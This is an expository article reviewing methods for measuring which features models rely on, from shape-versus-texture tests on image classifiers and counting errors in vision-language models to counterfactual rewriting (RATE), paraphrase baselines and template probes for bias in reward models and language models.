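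This is a serious weakness, but the restriction doesn't explain why texture answers outnumber shape answers. The ratio is about five to one with all labels and three to two with restricted ones, so lifting the restriction makes the preference for texture look stronger. But that preference is based on a minority of the images. Geirhos and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that many of their images seemed hard to recognise for both people and CNNs, and they plotted the share of usable answers beside the bias scores, since the formula for those scores leaves it out.

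### Removing a feature instead of opposing it

Burgert and colleagues measured how much networks rely on each cue, instead of which cue they follow when cues conflict. They argue that a network may follow a cue in a conflict because the cue is prominent, even if the network rarely relies on it for ordinary photographs.

They suppressed each feature in a different way:

- **Texture:** a bilateral filter smooths surfaces but leaves strong edges fairly sharp.
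- **Global shape:** the image is cut into a 3 × 3 grid and the pieces shuffled, which breaks up the object's outline.
- **Local shape:** the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as a wheel or a head.
- **Colour:** the image becomes greyscale.

To check that the edits affected mainly the intended feature, the researchers measured 800 ImageNet photographs before and after editing. They used two measures of fine detail for texture, and two measures of how well edges and gradients matched the original for shape. After the bilateral filter, the images kept 52% of their texture and 80% of their shape. After shuffling on a 6 × 6 grid, they kept 100% of their texture and 18% of their shape. However, shuffling creates new edges where the pieces meet, and the formula caps each score at 100%, so the texture score may hide fine detail that these edges added.

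The main experiment used 50 photographs from each of Geirhos and colleagues' 16 categories. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from a list of written names instead of icons and could answer "not clear". The table gives the share of accuracy that people and networks kept after each edit.

| | No global shape | No local shape | Reduced texture | No colour |
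|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling the pieces of each image cut the basic ResNet-50's accuracy to 28%, while reducing the texture left it at 80%. Each piece keeps its texture when shuffled, so shuffling should have done little harm if the network recognised objects mainly by texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mostly on local shape, and that the 2018 networks may have been responding to local shapes within the textures. Modern training greatly reduces the reliance on local shape without changing the network's design. CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, came closest to people.

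The comparison between 28% and 80% is imperfect because the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. These fractions come from different measures, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a network that relied equally on both features could still be affected more by the harsher edit. This is less of a concern because Burgert and colleagues found similar patterns across several datasets when they used a stronger blur to suppress texture.

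Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. As a control, the researchers drew the lines of an 8 × 8 shuffle over unshuffled photographs. The basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with full shuffling. The researchers correctly conclude that the lines can't explain the whole effect, but the lines could account for up to half of it. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so they aren't a pure control. The scoring rule matters a little too. An answer counted only if the network gave the right category a probability above one half. Counting the network's top answer instead raises the 28% to 36%.

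The 16 categories are also easy to tell apart. When Burgert and colleagues tested all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the average category kept 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% without local shape. Texture therefore matters more when the network has to make finer distinctions, such as between breeds of dog. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories. Zebras, corn and stone walls were among the categories that depended unusually little on local shape, which is reassuring, because a person would probably notice their patterns first too.

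Networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture than the others did, and networks trained on medical images relied more on colour. This supports the original conclusion that the features a network uses depend heavily on its training data.

### Rebuilding the test images

Kim and colleagues still aimed to measure shape and texture together but made a new set of images, called REFINED-BIAS. It covers ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses and iPods, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. Each category has 300 images, for a total of 6,000.

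To make a shape image, software found the object, blurred its surface and drew its contours in white on black. To make a texture image, software cut patches from inside the object, leaving out its outline, and rearranged them. People then removed the failed images, but the main analyses led to the same conclusions when repeated without this step.

The researchers asked 66 people to identify the new images and 22 people to identify both cues in the old ones. They used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement between people, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

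| | Old: shape | Old: texture | New: shape | New: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| Agreement between people | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| CNNs' accuracy, all labels allowed | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |

The new images are easier to recognise. Some of the improvement was inevitable, because each new image contains one cue instead of two competing ones. But an agreement of only 0.29 suggests that people often couldn't tell what the old textures were meant to be.

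Kim and colleagues also changed the score. They rank all of a network's possible labels from most to least likely and find the rank r of the correct one. The network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r over all the images with that cue. An image contributes 1 if the correct label ranks first and 1/2 if it ranks second. Shape and texture get separate scores, so a network can score high on both or low on both.

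By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 is almost equally sensitive to shape (0.56) and texture (0.57). On the old images, the same network has a shape bias of 22%. Kim and colleagues note that their result fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that the network doesn't depend strongly on texture.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny changes designed to fool it, gives the clearest example of how the old formula can mislead. On the old images, the ResNet-50 with the strongest version of this training has a shape bias of 74%, so it seems to have learned to use shape. On the new images, its sensitivities to shape (0.43) and texture (0.50) are both lower than the ordinary network's, so it seems to have become worse at recognising both.

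The new test also shows a more consistent relationship between shape preference and accuracy. On the old images, the more accurate networks tended to prefer texture among ResNet-50s with different training, but shape among networks of different designs. On the new images, the more accurate networks tended to prefer shape in both comparisons. The more accurate ResNet-50s also tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture, so the best networks seem to use both.

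Kim and colleagues criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for continuing to use ratios. The complaint about ratios seems weak, because Burgert and colleagues report a separate score for each feature and divide it only by each network's accuracy on unedited photographs, which was high for every network they tested.

Kim and colleagues compared their test with Burgert and colleagues' method on networks whose training should have increased their use of shape, for example because it included images with altered textures. The new test showed the expected increase for all four types of training, but Burgert and colleagues' method did not reliably show it. This is some evidence for the new test, but it assumes that the training worked as intended, which is one of the things such a test is meant to check.

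The choice of categories is probably the biggest weakness of REFINED-BIAS. When Kim and colleagues tried categories with less distinctive shapes and textures, none of the four types of training had a statistically significant effect. They take this as a reason to use distinctive categories, but it also means the results may not apply to the many ordinary objects without a distinctive shape or texture. Because the shape and texture scores come from different categories, they measure how well a network recognises the outline of an hourglass and the surface of a strawberry, but not which cue it would follow for a cat.

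The white outlines on black are also quite unlike photographs. Geirhos and colleagues turned to style transfer because line drawings had the same problem. Kim and colleagues reply that CNNs recognise 46% of the new shapes, so the difference can't be too severe. That is a fair reply for these categories, but Kim and colleagues chose the categories partly because networks could recognise them in this form.

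### What survives of the original claim

When CNNs of that period recognised either the shape or the texture in a stylised image, they usually recognised the texture, whereas people usually named the shape. Neither group of critics disputes this result, but both dispute what it implies about how the networks classify ordinary photographs.

The original claim about texture looks too strong. A network that depended mainly on texture wouldn't keep 80% of its accuracy with half the texture gone and then lose most of it when the pieces of the image are shuffled. A network with these results could still prefer texture when it conflicts with shape. But the texture in the stylised images was mixed with colour and small shapes, and it covered more of the picture, so even that preference may be weaker than it appears from the scores.

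These older networks also still differ from people, though in a new way. Without local shape, people kept 76% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%. Better training closed most of this gap, so it seems to reflect how researchers trained networks at the time. Burgert and colleagues present their results as evidence against an "inherent" texture bias in CNNs, but Geirhos and colleagues had already blamed the training data, so the two groups disagree less about the cause than the titles of their papers suggest.

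The original design also has advantages. Only images with conflicting cues can show which cue a network relies on more, since a network that loses one cue may switch to the other. The shape-bias score also gets some clear cases right. BagNets can't detect large shapes, and in Kim and colleagues' own results they have the lowest shape bias of all the CNNs on the old images, between 5% and 7%. The network trained on repainted photographs scored 81%. The score probably works for differences this large, but is much less trustworthy for ranking similar networks.

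Anyone who still uses the 1,280 images should report the shares of answers that match the shape, the texture and neither, and should let the network choose from all its labels. These changes would fix the problems with the formula and the restricted labels, but not the problems with the images.

### Familiar objects with an unfamiliar detail

A more recent example uses a different pair of cues, what a picture shows and what a model has learned about the object in it. This example is undisputed, if only because the right answer is obvious. Vision-language models answer written questions about images. When asked how many legs a dog in a photograph has, a model could count them or rely on having learned that dogs have four. Both methods give the same answer for almost every photograph of a dog, but not for a picture of a dog with five legs.

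Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made such pictures by having an image generator draw common animals from the side and then add a leg to each. After checking the results by hand, they had 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had. The models answered every question about a sample of unedited pictures correctly, but were right about only 2.1% of the edited animals. Of their wrong answers, 94% gave the animal's usual number of legs.

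This design avoids some of the problems with the stylised images. The question determines which cue the model should use, so following memory is a mistake and not just a preference. The researchers also counted every answer, including those that matched neither cue. Across the seven tasks, which included logos with an extra stripe and flags with a missing star, the models were right 17% of the time and gave the expected wrong answer 76% of the time.

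The extra legs must be visible in most of the pictures, because Moondream-2B, a small model with special training in counting, got 74% of the animals right. Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of the image-processing part of another small model, LLaVA-OneVision. The classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time, but the full model did no better than chance and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the information about the extra leg was available but the language part of the model overrode it.

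This second piece of evidence has two weaknesses. The five-legged pictures had been through an extra round of editing, so the simple classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of the extra leg. The full model was also poor at counting in general, with only 66% accuracy at telling four plain rectangles from five.

Other edits support the idea that recognising the object triggers the remembered answer. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy across the seven tasks rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of expected wrong answers fell from 76% to 35%. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" above a shoe, lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Telling the models to rely solely on what was visible raised it by only about 2 points.

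Newer models did better on some of these tasks. GPT-5 got 85% of the altered chessboards right, compared with 44% for the best of the original five models, but still only 5% of the animals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on a different set of edited images. On the counting questions, GPT-5 was right 15% of the time and gave the answer that prior knowledge would suggest 84% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 20% and 74%. But GPT-5 was right 85% of the time on edited industrial images, so how much a model relies on prior knowledge depends a lot on the subject.

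Both models were about a year old by then, and these figures shouldn't be applied to their successors. *CounterCount* (2026) runs a similar test on 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and likewise scores correct counts separately from answers that give the usual number. It turns off the models' step-by-step reasoning for most of its tests. This could affect the results, because Vo and colleagues found that models were less likely to give the remembered answer when they reasoned for longer, and that accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning lengthened, then fell.

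## Rewriting text to change one attribute

A language model asked to make a film review negative and change nothing else usually returns a fluent negative review, but it often also changes the spelling, tone or length. These unintended changes are easier to miss in a fluent paragraph than the false edges in a shuffled photograph.

Much of the research on this problem concerns reward models, which score a language model's responses. Developers train language models to produce responses that get high scores, so a reward model that favours flattery will probably lead to a flattering language model. Because a reward model gives a number rather than a category, a tester can measure how much an attribute changes the score.

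### The average treatment effect

Let R(y) be the score for a response y. Let y(1) be a version of the response that has some attribute, such as a positive tone, and let y(0) be a version that lacks the attribute but is otherwise identical. The average treatment effect (ATE) of the attribute is the mean difference between their scores over many responses:

ATE = average of [R(y(1)) − R(y(0))]

A dataset normally contains only one version of each text, either with the attribute or without it. The obvious substitute for comparing both versions is to subtract the average score of the texts without the attribute from the average score of the texts with it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call this the naive method and explain that it mixes the effect of the attribute with the effects of everything correlated with it in the data.

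In their example, the negative texts in a dataset tend to have more typos than the positive ones. To use invented numbers, suppose that tone has no effect on a reward model's score, that having any typos lowers the score by 2 points, and that 60% of the negative texts and 10% of the positive ones have typos. The negative texts lose 1.2 points on average and the positive ones 0.2, so a positive tone appears to add 1 point even though its true effect is zero.

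The ATE can also hide differences between groups of texts. Making a helpful answer unhelpful might lower its score more than making an unhelpful answer helpful would raise it. Reber and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect separately for texts that originally had the attribute and texts that didn't. Their ATE is the average of these two estimates, weighted by the number of texts in each group.

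### What goes wrong with one rewrite

To get the missing version of each text, Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite it. If a text y has the attribute, we can write Re(y, 0) for the rewrite that removes it. The simplest estimate of the attribute's effect on that text is R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)). This would be correct if the rewrite were perfect. In practice it has an error:

ε = R(Re(y, 0)) − R(y(0))

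This is the score of the actual rewrite minus the score of the perfect one. Nobody can calculate it for a particular text, because that would require the perfect rewrite.

GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. Reber and colleagues used this to show how large the error can be. They added typos to 30% of the words in film reviews, but only in reviews that start with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. One review originally began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o deleted "It wsa" so that the review began with "Great", and also fixed the spelling. When they asked it to make the review start with a vowel again, it added "It was".

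| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

With one rewrite, the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. The 2-point difference must come mainly from the typos rather than the vowel, since the score didn't change when "It was" returned.

Off-target changes can do different kinds of harm. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for calibrating language models that judge other models' answers, divides the effect of a rewrite into the intended change, accidental changes to the quality the judge is supposed to assess, other unintended changes, and random noise. A rewrite can contain errors as long as they are small compared with the intended change. For the misspelled review, the intended change had no visible effect, so even a small error would have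 dominated the result.

### Rewriting the rewrite

Reber and colleagues' solution is to ignore the original's score and compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o has corrected both, so the typos no longer matter. The procedure, which they call RATE, has four steps:

1. Label each text according to whether it has the attribute.
2. Ask a language model to reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to reverse the attribute again in the rewritten text.
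4. Take the score of the rewrite that has the attribute, subtract the score of the rewrite that lacks it, and average the differences over all the texts.

For the misspelled review this gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

Another review in the same experiment originally began "My girlfriend". To make it start with a vowel, GPT-4o wrote "An ex-girlfriend", and its second rewrite began "My ex-girlfriend". The change from girlfriend to ex-girlfriend was unnecessary, but it appears in both rewrites, so it can't explain any difference between their scores. The original and the two rewrites scored −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1, respectively. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives −0.1, whereas comparing the first rewrite with the original happens to give exactly zero. The correction works on average but can make an individual estimate slightly worse.

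One of the two assumptions in the mathematical argument for RATE is that the off-target properties of a rewrite don't depend on its direction. For example, GPT-4o must be equally likely to fix typos whether it is adding a vowel or removing one. It doesn't have to make the same changes every time, as long as they come from the same probability distribution.

The other assumption is that the effects are additive. The score must be the sum of a part A, which depends on the attribute and on the properties that rewriting never changes, and a part B, which depends on the properties that rewriting might change. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then:

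[A(with) + average B] − [A(without) + average B] = A(with) − A(without)

The average of B is the same on both sides, so it cancels and leaves the true effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, with bounded scores and independently sampled texts, RATE has no systematic error. Its random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts, so quadrupling the number of texts halves the error. They describe the assumptions as sufficient conditions and say the theorem is meant only to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer in some circumstances.

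Additivity fails for a classifier that follows the "and" rule from HappyFaces, because the effect of the word depends on the face. Reward models can have similar interactions. If tone affects a reward model's score only in well-formatted answers, RATE will measure the effect of tone in GPT-4o's well-formatted rewrites, which may be larger than its effect in the poorly formatted originals.

### When lengthening and shortening make different errors

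The assumption about direction is doubtful for length. A rewriter will often add facts or examples when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. These changes go in opposite directions, so they don't cancel.

Suppose a reward model gives half a point for each relevant fact, 1 point for tidy formatting and nothing for length. A short, untidy answer with three facts scores 1.5. The rewriter lengthens it, tidying the formatting and adding two facts, which raises the score to 3.5. The rewriter then shortens the new version, removing two facts but leaving it tidy, which lowers the score to 2.5. Length appears to add 2 points if the long version is compared with the original, but 1 point if it is compared with the second rewrite, as in RATE. RATE has removed the error due to tidiness but not the error due to the added facts. A tester who thinks a longer answer should contain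 more facts may count them as part of the attribute, in which case 1 point is correct.

Some of Reber and colleagues' rewrites may have this problem. Their paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. Lengthening the four short answers raised their scores by an average of 0.029, but shortening them again lowered the scores by only 0.004. Part of the initial gain was probably due to better writing, since one of the originals didn't use capital letters. But the shortened rewrite of an answer about solid-state drives still explains its first point, which the original only listed. If shortening doesn't fully undo lengthening, the two rewrites differ less in length than the original and the first rewrite do, which makes the estimated effect smaller. Eight answers are too few to settle this, but anyone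 who uses RATE to study length should check how much the two rewrites differ in length.

Errors can also depend on the rewrite when text is corrected repeatedly. If a rewriter fixed only half of the remaining typos each time, the second rewrite would be cleaner than the first, and RATE's estimate of the attribute's effect would include part of that improvement.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, edit in both directions for a different purpose. They train a language model to propose explanations of why a reward model preferred one response to another, such as that the preferred response gives a concrete example. To check an explanation, they add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. For one version of their system, 65% of explanations passed the addition test and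 59% passed the removal test, and most other versions had a gap in the same direction. Off-target improvements could have caused this gap, because a rewriter that improves every text will help additions raise the score and prevent some removals from lowering it. Passing both tests is the result least likely to come from such improvements, and only 48% of the explanations did so.

RATE also can't help when the attribute doesn't apply to a text. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o had trouble making a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative. After two rewrites, the clothes in the question were "annoyingly the same size". GPT-4o also sometimes answered questions instead of rewriting them, until the researchers told it not to. They conclude that people have to read samples of the rewrites and revise the instructions. Another check is to compare the original scores with the scores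 after two rewrites. If rewriting changed only the attribute, reversing it twice should restore the original distribution of scores, so any shift reveals off-target changes.

### Testing RATE with planted correlations

Reber and colleagues checked RATE's accuracy on cases where they already knew the true effect, including the reviews with planted typos. As they added more typos to the reviews that start with a vowel, the naive method and the single rewrite gave increasingly negative estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

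In another test, the researchers used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of review length. Length should have little effect on the classifier, and that effect should stay the same if the mix of reviews changes. They selected reviews to make length and sentiment increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative review was short. The naive estimates followed the correlation closely. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimates became slightly more negative as the correlation grew, while RATE's did not.

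At the end of that series, length and sentiment were perfectly confounded, so comparing the selected reviews could not have separated them. RATE could separate them because GPT-4o supplied the missing combinations, short positive reviews and long negative ones.

The researchers' third test used an attribute that should have a real effect, the helpfulness of an answer. As they increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, the naive estimate rose, while the estimates from the two rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, with RATE's the steadier. But a constant estimate is weaker evidence of accuracy than a match with a known effect, because a method could be wrong by the same amount every time.

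These results are good evidence that RATE removes the errors caused by changes GPT-4o makes whichever direction it rewrites in, such as correcting typos. They don't cover the harder case, in which the rewriter adds something useful in one direction and removes it in the other. The method is cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

### Whether reward models prefer long answers

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several highly ranked reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. The researchers suggest that "length bias", a widely reported tendency of reward models to favour long answers, may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. Long answers could score well because they tend to be better in other ways.

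The difference also affects how well fixes to reward models appear to work. The company NCSOFT modified a reward model called FsfairX to reduce several biases, including one towards length. According to the RATE estimates, the modification reduced the length bias less than the naive estimates suggest, and it may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

Later papers still treat length bias as real. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists it among known biases because reward models often give long responses high scores regardless of helpfulness. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) measures it on math problems by grouping answers by length and averaging the predicted rewards in each group. This is similar to the naive method, and longer answers might score higher because they contain more of the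 reasoning.

RATE's result makes a large effect of length by itself less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the estimate depends on how GPT-4o lengthens and shortens text. Even if long answers earn higher scores because of other features that usually accompany length, a language model trained on those scores may still learn to write long answers.

### The objection that every edit is a compound treatment

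RATE deals with rewrites that change too much. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that even the smallest edit is ambiguous. To change a patient's gender in a medical question, a tester might replace "male" with "female", swap the pronouns or change the patient's name. Each edit changes the gender but also changes particular words, and a language model might react to those words. Statisticians call an intervention that combines several changes a compound treatment.

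Statisticians often assume that all versions of a treatment have the same effect. Yang and colleagues think this assumption fails for language models because their answers can depend on wording that doesn't change the meaning. If so, the effect of gender on a model's answer is not well defined until the tester specifies how the text expresses gender.

The paper mentions three ways to handle an edit that has several possible versions. A tester could specify the edit so precisely that only one version remains, make the change in many different ways and check that the effect is stable, or estimate the average effect over the versions and compare it with a baseline. The paper develops the third option, using paraphrases as the baseline. If rewording a question changes the answer as often as changing the patient's gender does, the answers to the edited questions are not evidence of a special sensitivity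 to gender.

An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should have made no difference. Swapping the gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1% of cases, and the difference between the two rates was small enough to be due to chance, so the first figure alone isn't clear evidence of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often, in 7.4% of cases for gender swaps and 6.0% for paraphrases. That difference of 1.4 percentage points was statistically significant, so the larger model probably did respond to gender, but only slightly.

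### Matching the size of the edit

A paraphrase is a fair comparison only if it changes about as much of the text as the edit does. Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with paraphrases that changed between 5% and 60% of the tokens (words and word fragments). When they asked the model whether patients could manage their condition at home, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% for the smallest paraphrases to 14% for the largest.

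They therefore match each paraphrase to its edit by the share of tokens changed. They ask GPT-5.2 to paraphrase the original while changing the same share as the edit, measure the result, and let it try again, up to 50 times. If no paraphrase comes within half a percentage point of the target, they normally use the closest one that doesn't exceed it. As a simpler comparison, they also put an irrelevant fixed sentence before the original text, such as one about a family member coming to the appointment.

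Two controls check whether the comparison works:

- **Positive control:** the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male. The answer changed for 87% of patients with the 8B model and 96% with the 70B model, which exceeded the rate for paraphrases by 84 and 96 percentage points. The test can therefore detect a large effect.
- **Negative control:** they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. For the 8B model, four of their five measures found no more change than for paraphrases, and the fifth was just past the usual threshold for significance. The 70B model also showed little effect.

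These controls are at the two extremes, and they don't show whether the test can detect a moderate bias in 100 medical cases.

### Results with the paraphrase baseline

Yang and colleagues reanalysed MedPerturb, a set of 100 medical cases that earlier researchers had used to argue that language models are too sensitive to a patient's gender and writing style. The models had to decide whether each patient could stay at home, should visit a clinic or needed resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as "really" and exclamation marks.

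With two Llama models and five measures of change, this made 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, all for colourful language on the 8B model. None of the tests involving gender was significant.

Finding only 5 significant results in 120 tests makes the evidence against an effect look stronger than it is. The tests aren't independent, because they apply five measures to the same 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Three of the measures use only the final yes or no, and Yang and colleagues' simulations show that these measures miss many real effects. For example, the 8B model classified 99 of the 100 patients as needing resources before any edits, so two of these measures couldn't detect an effect of any size. The two measures that use the probabilities the model gives to each answer account for four of the five significant results.

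Yang and colleagues found a clear positive result with a different dataset, biographies of professors and nurses. They swapped the gender in each biography and asked two Qwen3 models for the person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. If a model had considered the two professions equally likely, the probability of "professor" would fall from 50% to about 38%.

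But a shift of 0.5 in the log-odds rarely changed the answer, because the models were usually far more certain than that. Their log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20. For the larger model, swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. A tester who only counted changed answers might have concluded that the model's bias was negligible.

The researchers also checked whether it is enough to compare an edit's effect with the random variation in a model's answers to repeated runs of the same text. In MedPerturb, 14 of the 24 comparisons exceeded this variation, but 12 of those 14 weren't significant against the paraphrases. The two tests differ in other ways, so the paraphrases may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a tester who controls only for randomness in the answers is likely to report too many effects.

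### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrases may not always preserve meaning. A paraphrase that changes the meaning can change the answer for a good reason, which makes the baseline too high and the test too strict. They advise reading a negative result as a failure to distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, not as proof that the attribute has no effect.

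In one of their own examples, a patient reports a "somewhat intense ache" after sneezing. To match a gender edit that changed one token, GPT-5.2 replaced "somewhat" with "fairly", which arguably makes the pain sound a little worse. To match a much longer edit to the same case, it added that the pain isn't a sharp stab and that the affected side is unpredictable. The patient had mentioned neither, so a doctor might reasonably answer this version differently.

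Large edits are also hard to match with paraphrases. When an edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases were within tolerance, and the rest changed too little. This makes the baseline too lenient for some of the colourful edits, although the shortfall was small for most. For gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases were within tolerance.

The baseline that adds an irrelevant fixed sentence partly addresses the worry about meaning, because it leaves the original text intact. The gender edits didn't differ significantly from this baseline either, so altered meanings in the paraphrases probably don't explain the gender results, though the small number of cases might.

 

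A bigger weakness is that most of the tests compare only the size of the changes, not their direction. Suppose paraphrases raise a model's log-odds by 1 half the time and lower them by 1 the other half, while changing a person's race always raises them by 1. The average size of the change is 1 in both cases, so a test that compares sizes finds no difference, even though the paraphrases have no effect on average and changing race consistently raises the log-odds.

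Yang and colleagues reanalyzed DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people, such as whether to approve an application. They compared 14 demographic profiles with a white, 60-year-old man in 70 scenarios. For the 70B Llama model, changing the race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. None of the 14 profiles differed significantly from the paraphrase baseline, but the tests measured only the size of the shifts, so they may have missed a consistent shift in one direction. The researchers note that their directional method applies less directly here because each profile is compared with one fixed reference. A simpler directional test would compare the average shift for each profile with the average shift for its paraphrases. Without such a test, the result is weak evidence that the model ignores race.

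### Cancelling errors and setting a noise floor

RATE and the paraphrase baseline correct for different errors. RATE estimates how far an attribute moves a score and in which direction. Random reactions to wording tend to average out in such an estimate, but a rewriter's habits don't, so RATE uses a second rewrite to cancel them. The paraphrase baseline is mainly useful for measures that count changes in either direction, such as the share of changed answers. Random reactions add up in these measures, so even a model that ignores the attribute will get a result above zero. The paraphrases show how large a result to expect from such a model.

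| | RATE | Paraphrase baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Average change in score, with its direction | Whether an edit changes outputs more than rewording does |
| Corrects for | Off-target changes that the rewriter makes in both directions | General sensitivity to wording |
| Main risk | Errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite | Paraphrases that change the meaning |

RATE gives the same estimate as a single rewrite when an edit is exactly reversible. For example, if a program changes "he" to "she" and back, the second rewrite is identical to the original. The paraphrase baseline is still informative in that case, but unlike RATE, it doesn't correct the estimate of how many points an attribute is worth.

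Yang and colleagues' analysis of the biographies has some of the advantages of both. It codes a change to female as +1 and a change to male as −1, and estimates how the log-odds vary with this number. In a balanced set of biographies, anything that both edits do equally, such as making the text slightly less natural, cancels out. Like RATE, the analysis uses opposite edits to remove a shared error, but neither method removes an effect that depends on the direction of the edit.

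### Templates that state a person's race

Template-based probes seem to avoid the problems with rewriting. A template is a sentence with a gap, such as "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage". A program fills the gap with each group's name, so the sentences differ only in that name. If a sentiment classifier rates one group's sentences as more negative, the tester concludes that the classifier is biased against that group.

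In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) trained several families of language models to classify sentiment and tested them on three sets of templates about race. For each group, they compared how often a model wrongly classified positive or neutral sentences as negative with the average over all groups. Surprisingly, many of the models made this error unusually often for sentences with the word "White". These models also wrongly classified White-associated sentences as positive less often than other groups' sentences.

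Similar patterns appeared when the researchers asked models for the sentiment directly, without training them for the task, so training probably wasn't the cause. The models often treated sentences about African Americans similarly.

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are prejudiced against white people. They attribute the result to markedness, the habit of mentioning a characteristic only when it differs from what writers expect readers to assume. American writers often refer to a "Black president" but call a white one "the president". The phrase "White president" is unusual, so a model may be reacting to the wording itself or to the kinds of text where it appears.

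This explanation is plausible but untested. Kohankhaki and colleagues say a proper test would probably require training a language model from scratch on text that mentions race consistently, which would be very expensive. They did find similar irregularities for gender and sexuality, where the default groups also tend to go unmentioned. The gaps were smallest for Llama 3 8B, one of the newest models they trained, so the problem may be less severe in newer models.

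If markedness is the cause, changing "Black" to "White" is a compound treatment, because it changes both the group and how unusual the sentence is. RATE wouldn't separate the two, since changing the word back would restore the original sentence exactly. A paraphrase that kept "White" would also keep the unusual phrase.

The rest of the template can affect the result too. An earlier paper, *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested this by rewording existing templates by hand without changing their meaning and checking whether the measured bias stayed the same. A tester who uses only one wording can't tell how much the result depends on that wording.

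Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest comparing sentences that state a person's race with sentences that don't, such as "a White CEO" with "a CEO". If the model treats "a White CEO" much more negatively, the explicit mention of race may be responsible. But this comparison isn't exact, because "a CEO" could refer to someone of any race, and the tester has to know which group is the default in the model's training data.

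They also recommend using texts whose authors or subjects belong to known groups, with the group recorded separately instead of stated in the text. This avoids inserting unnatural words. But natural texts can also differ in topic, dialect and many other ways, so the tester again faces the confounding that made the naive method unreliable.

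## What to hold fixed when features depend on each other

A migraine can make a person sensitive to light, and light can make a headache worse. Suppose a classifier guesses a patient's illness from a medical forum post, and a tester wants to know how the classifier responds to light sensitivity. The tester removes the light sensitivity from a post that reports both severe light sensitivity and a severe headache. If nothing else in the text may change, the headache stays severe. But if the post should describe the same patient without light sensitivity, the headache should probably be milder, because light would no longer make it as bad.

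A causal graph shows the problem. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

```
           light sensitivity
          ↗                 ↘
illness  ─────────────────→  headache
```

This graph is a simplified part of one that Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, use to generate test posts. They code each symptom as 0 (absent), 1 (mild) or 2 (strong). For a migraine patient without a blocked nose, the headache is

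headache = 0.7 + 0.3 × light sensitivity + noise, rounded to 0, 1 or 2.

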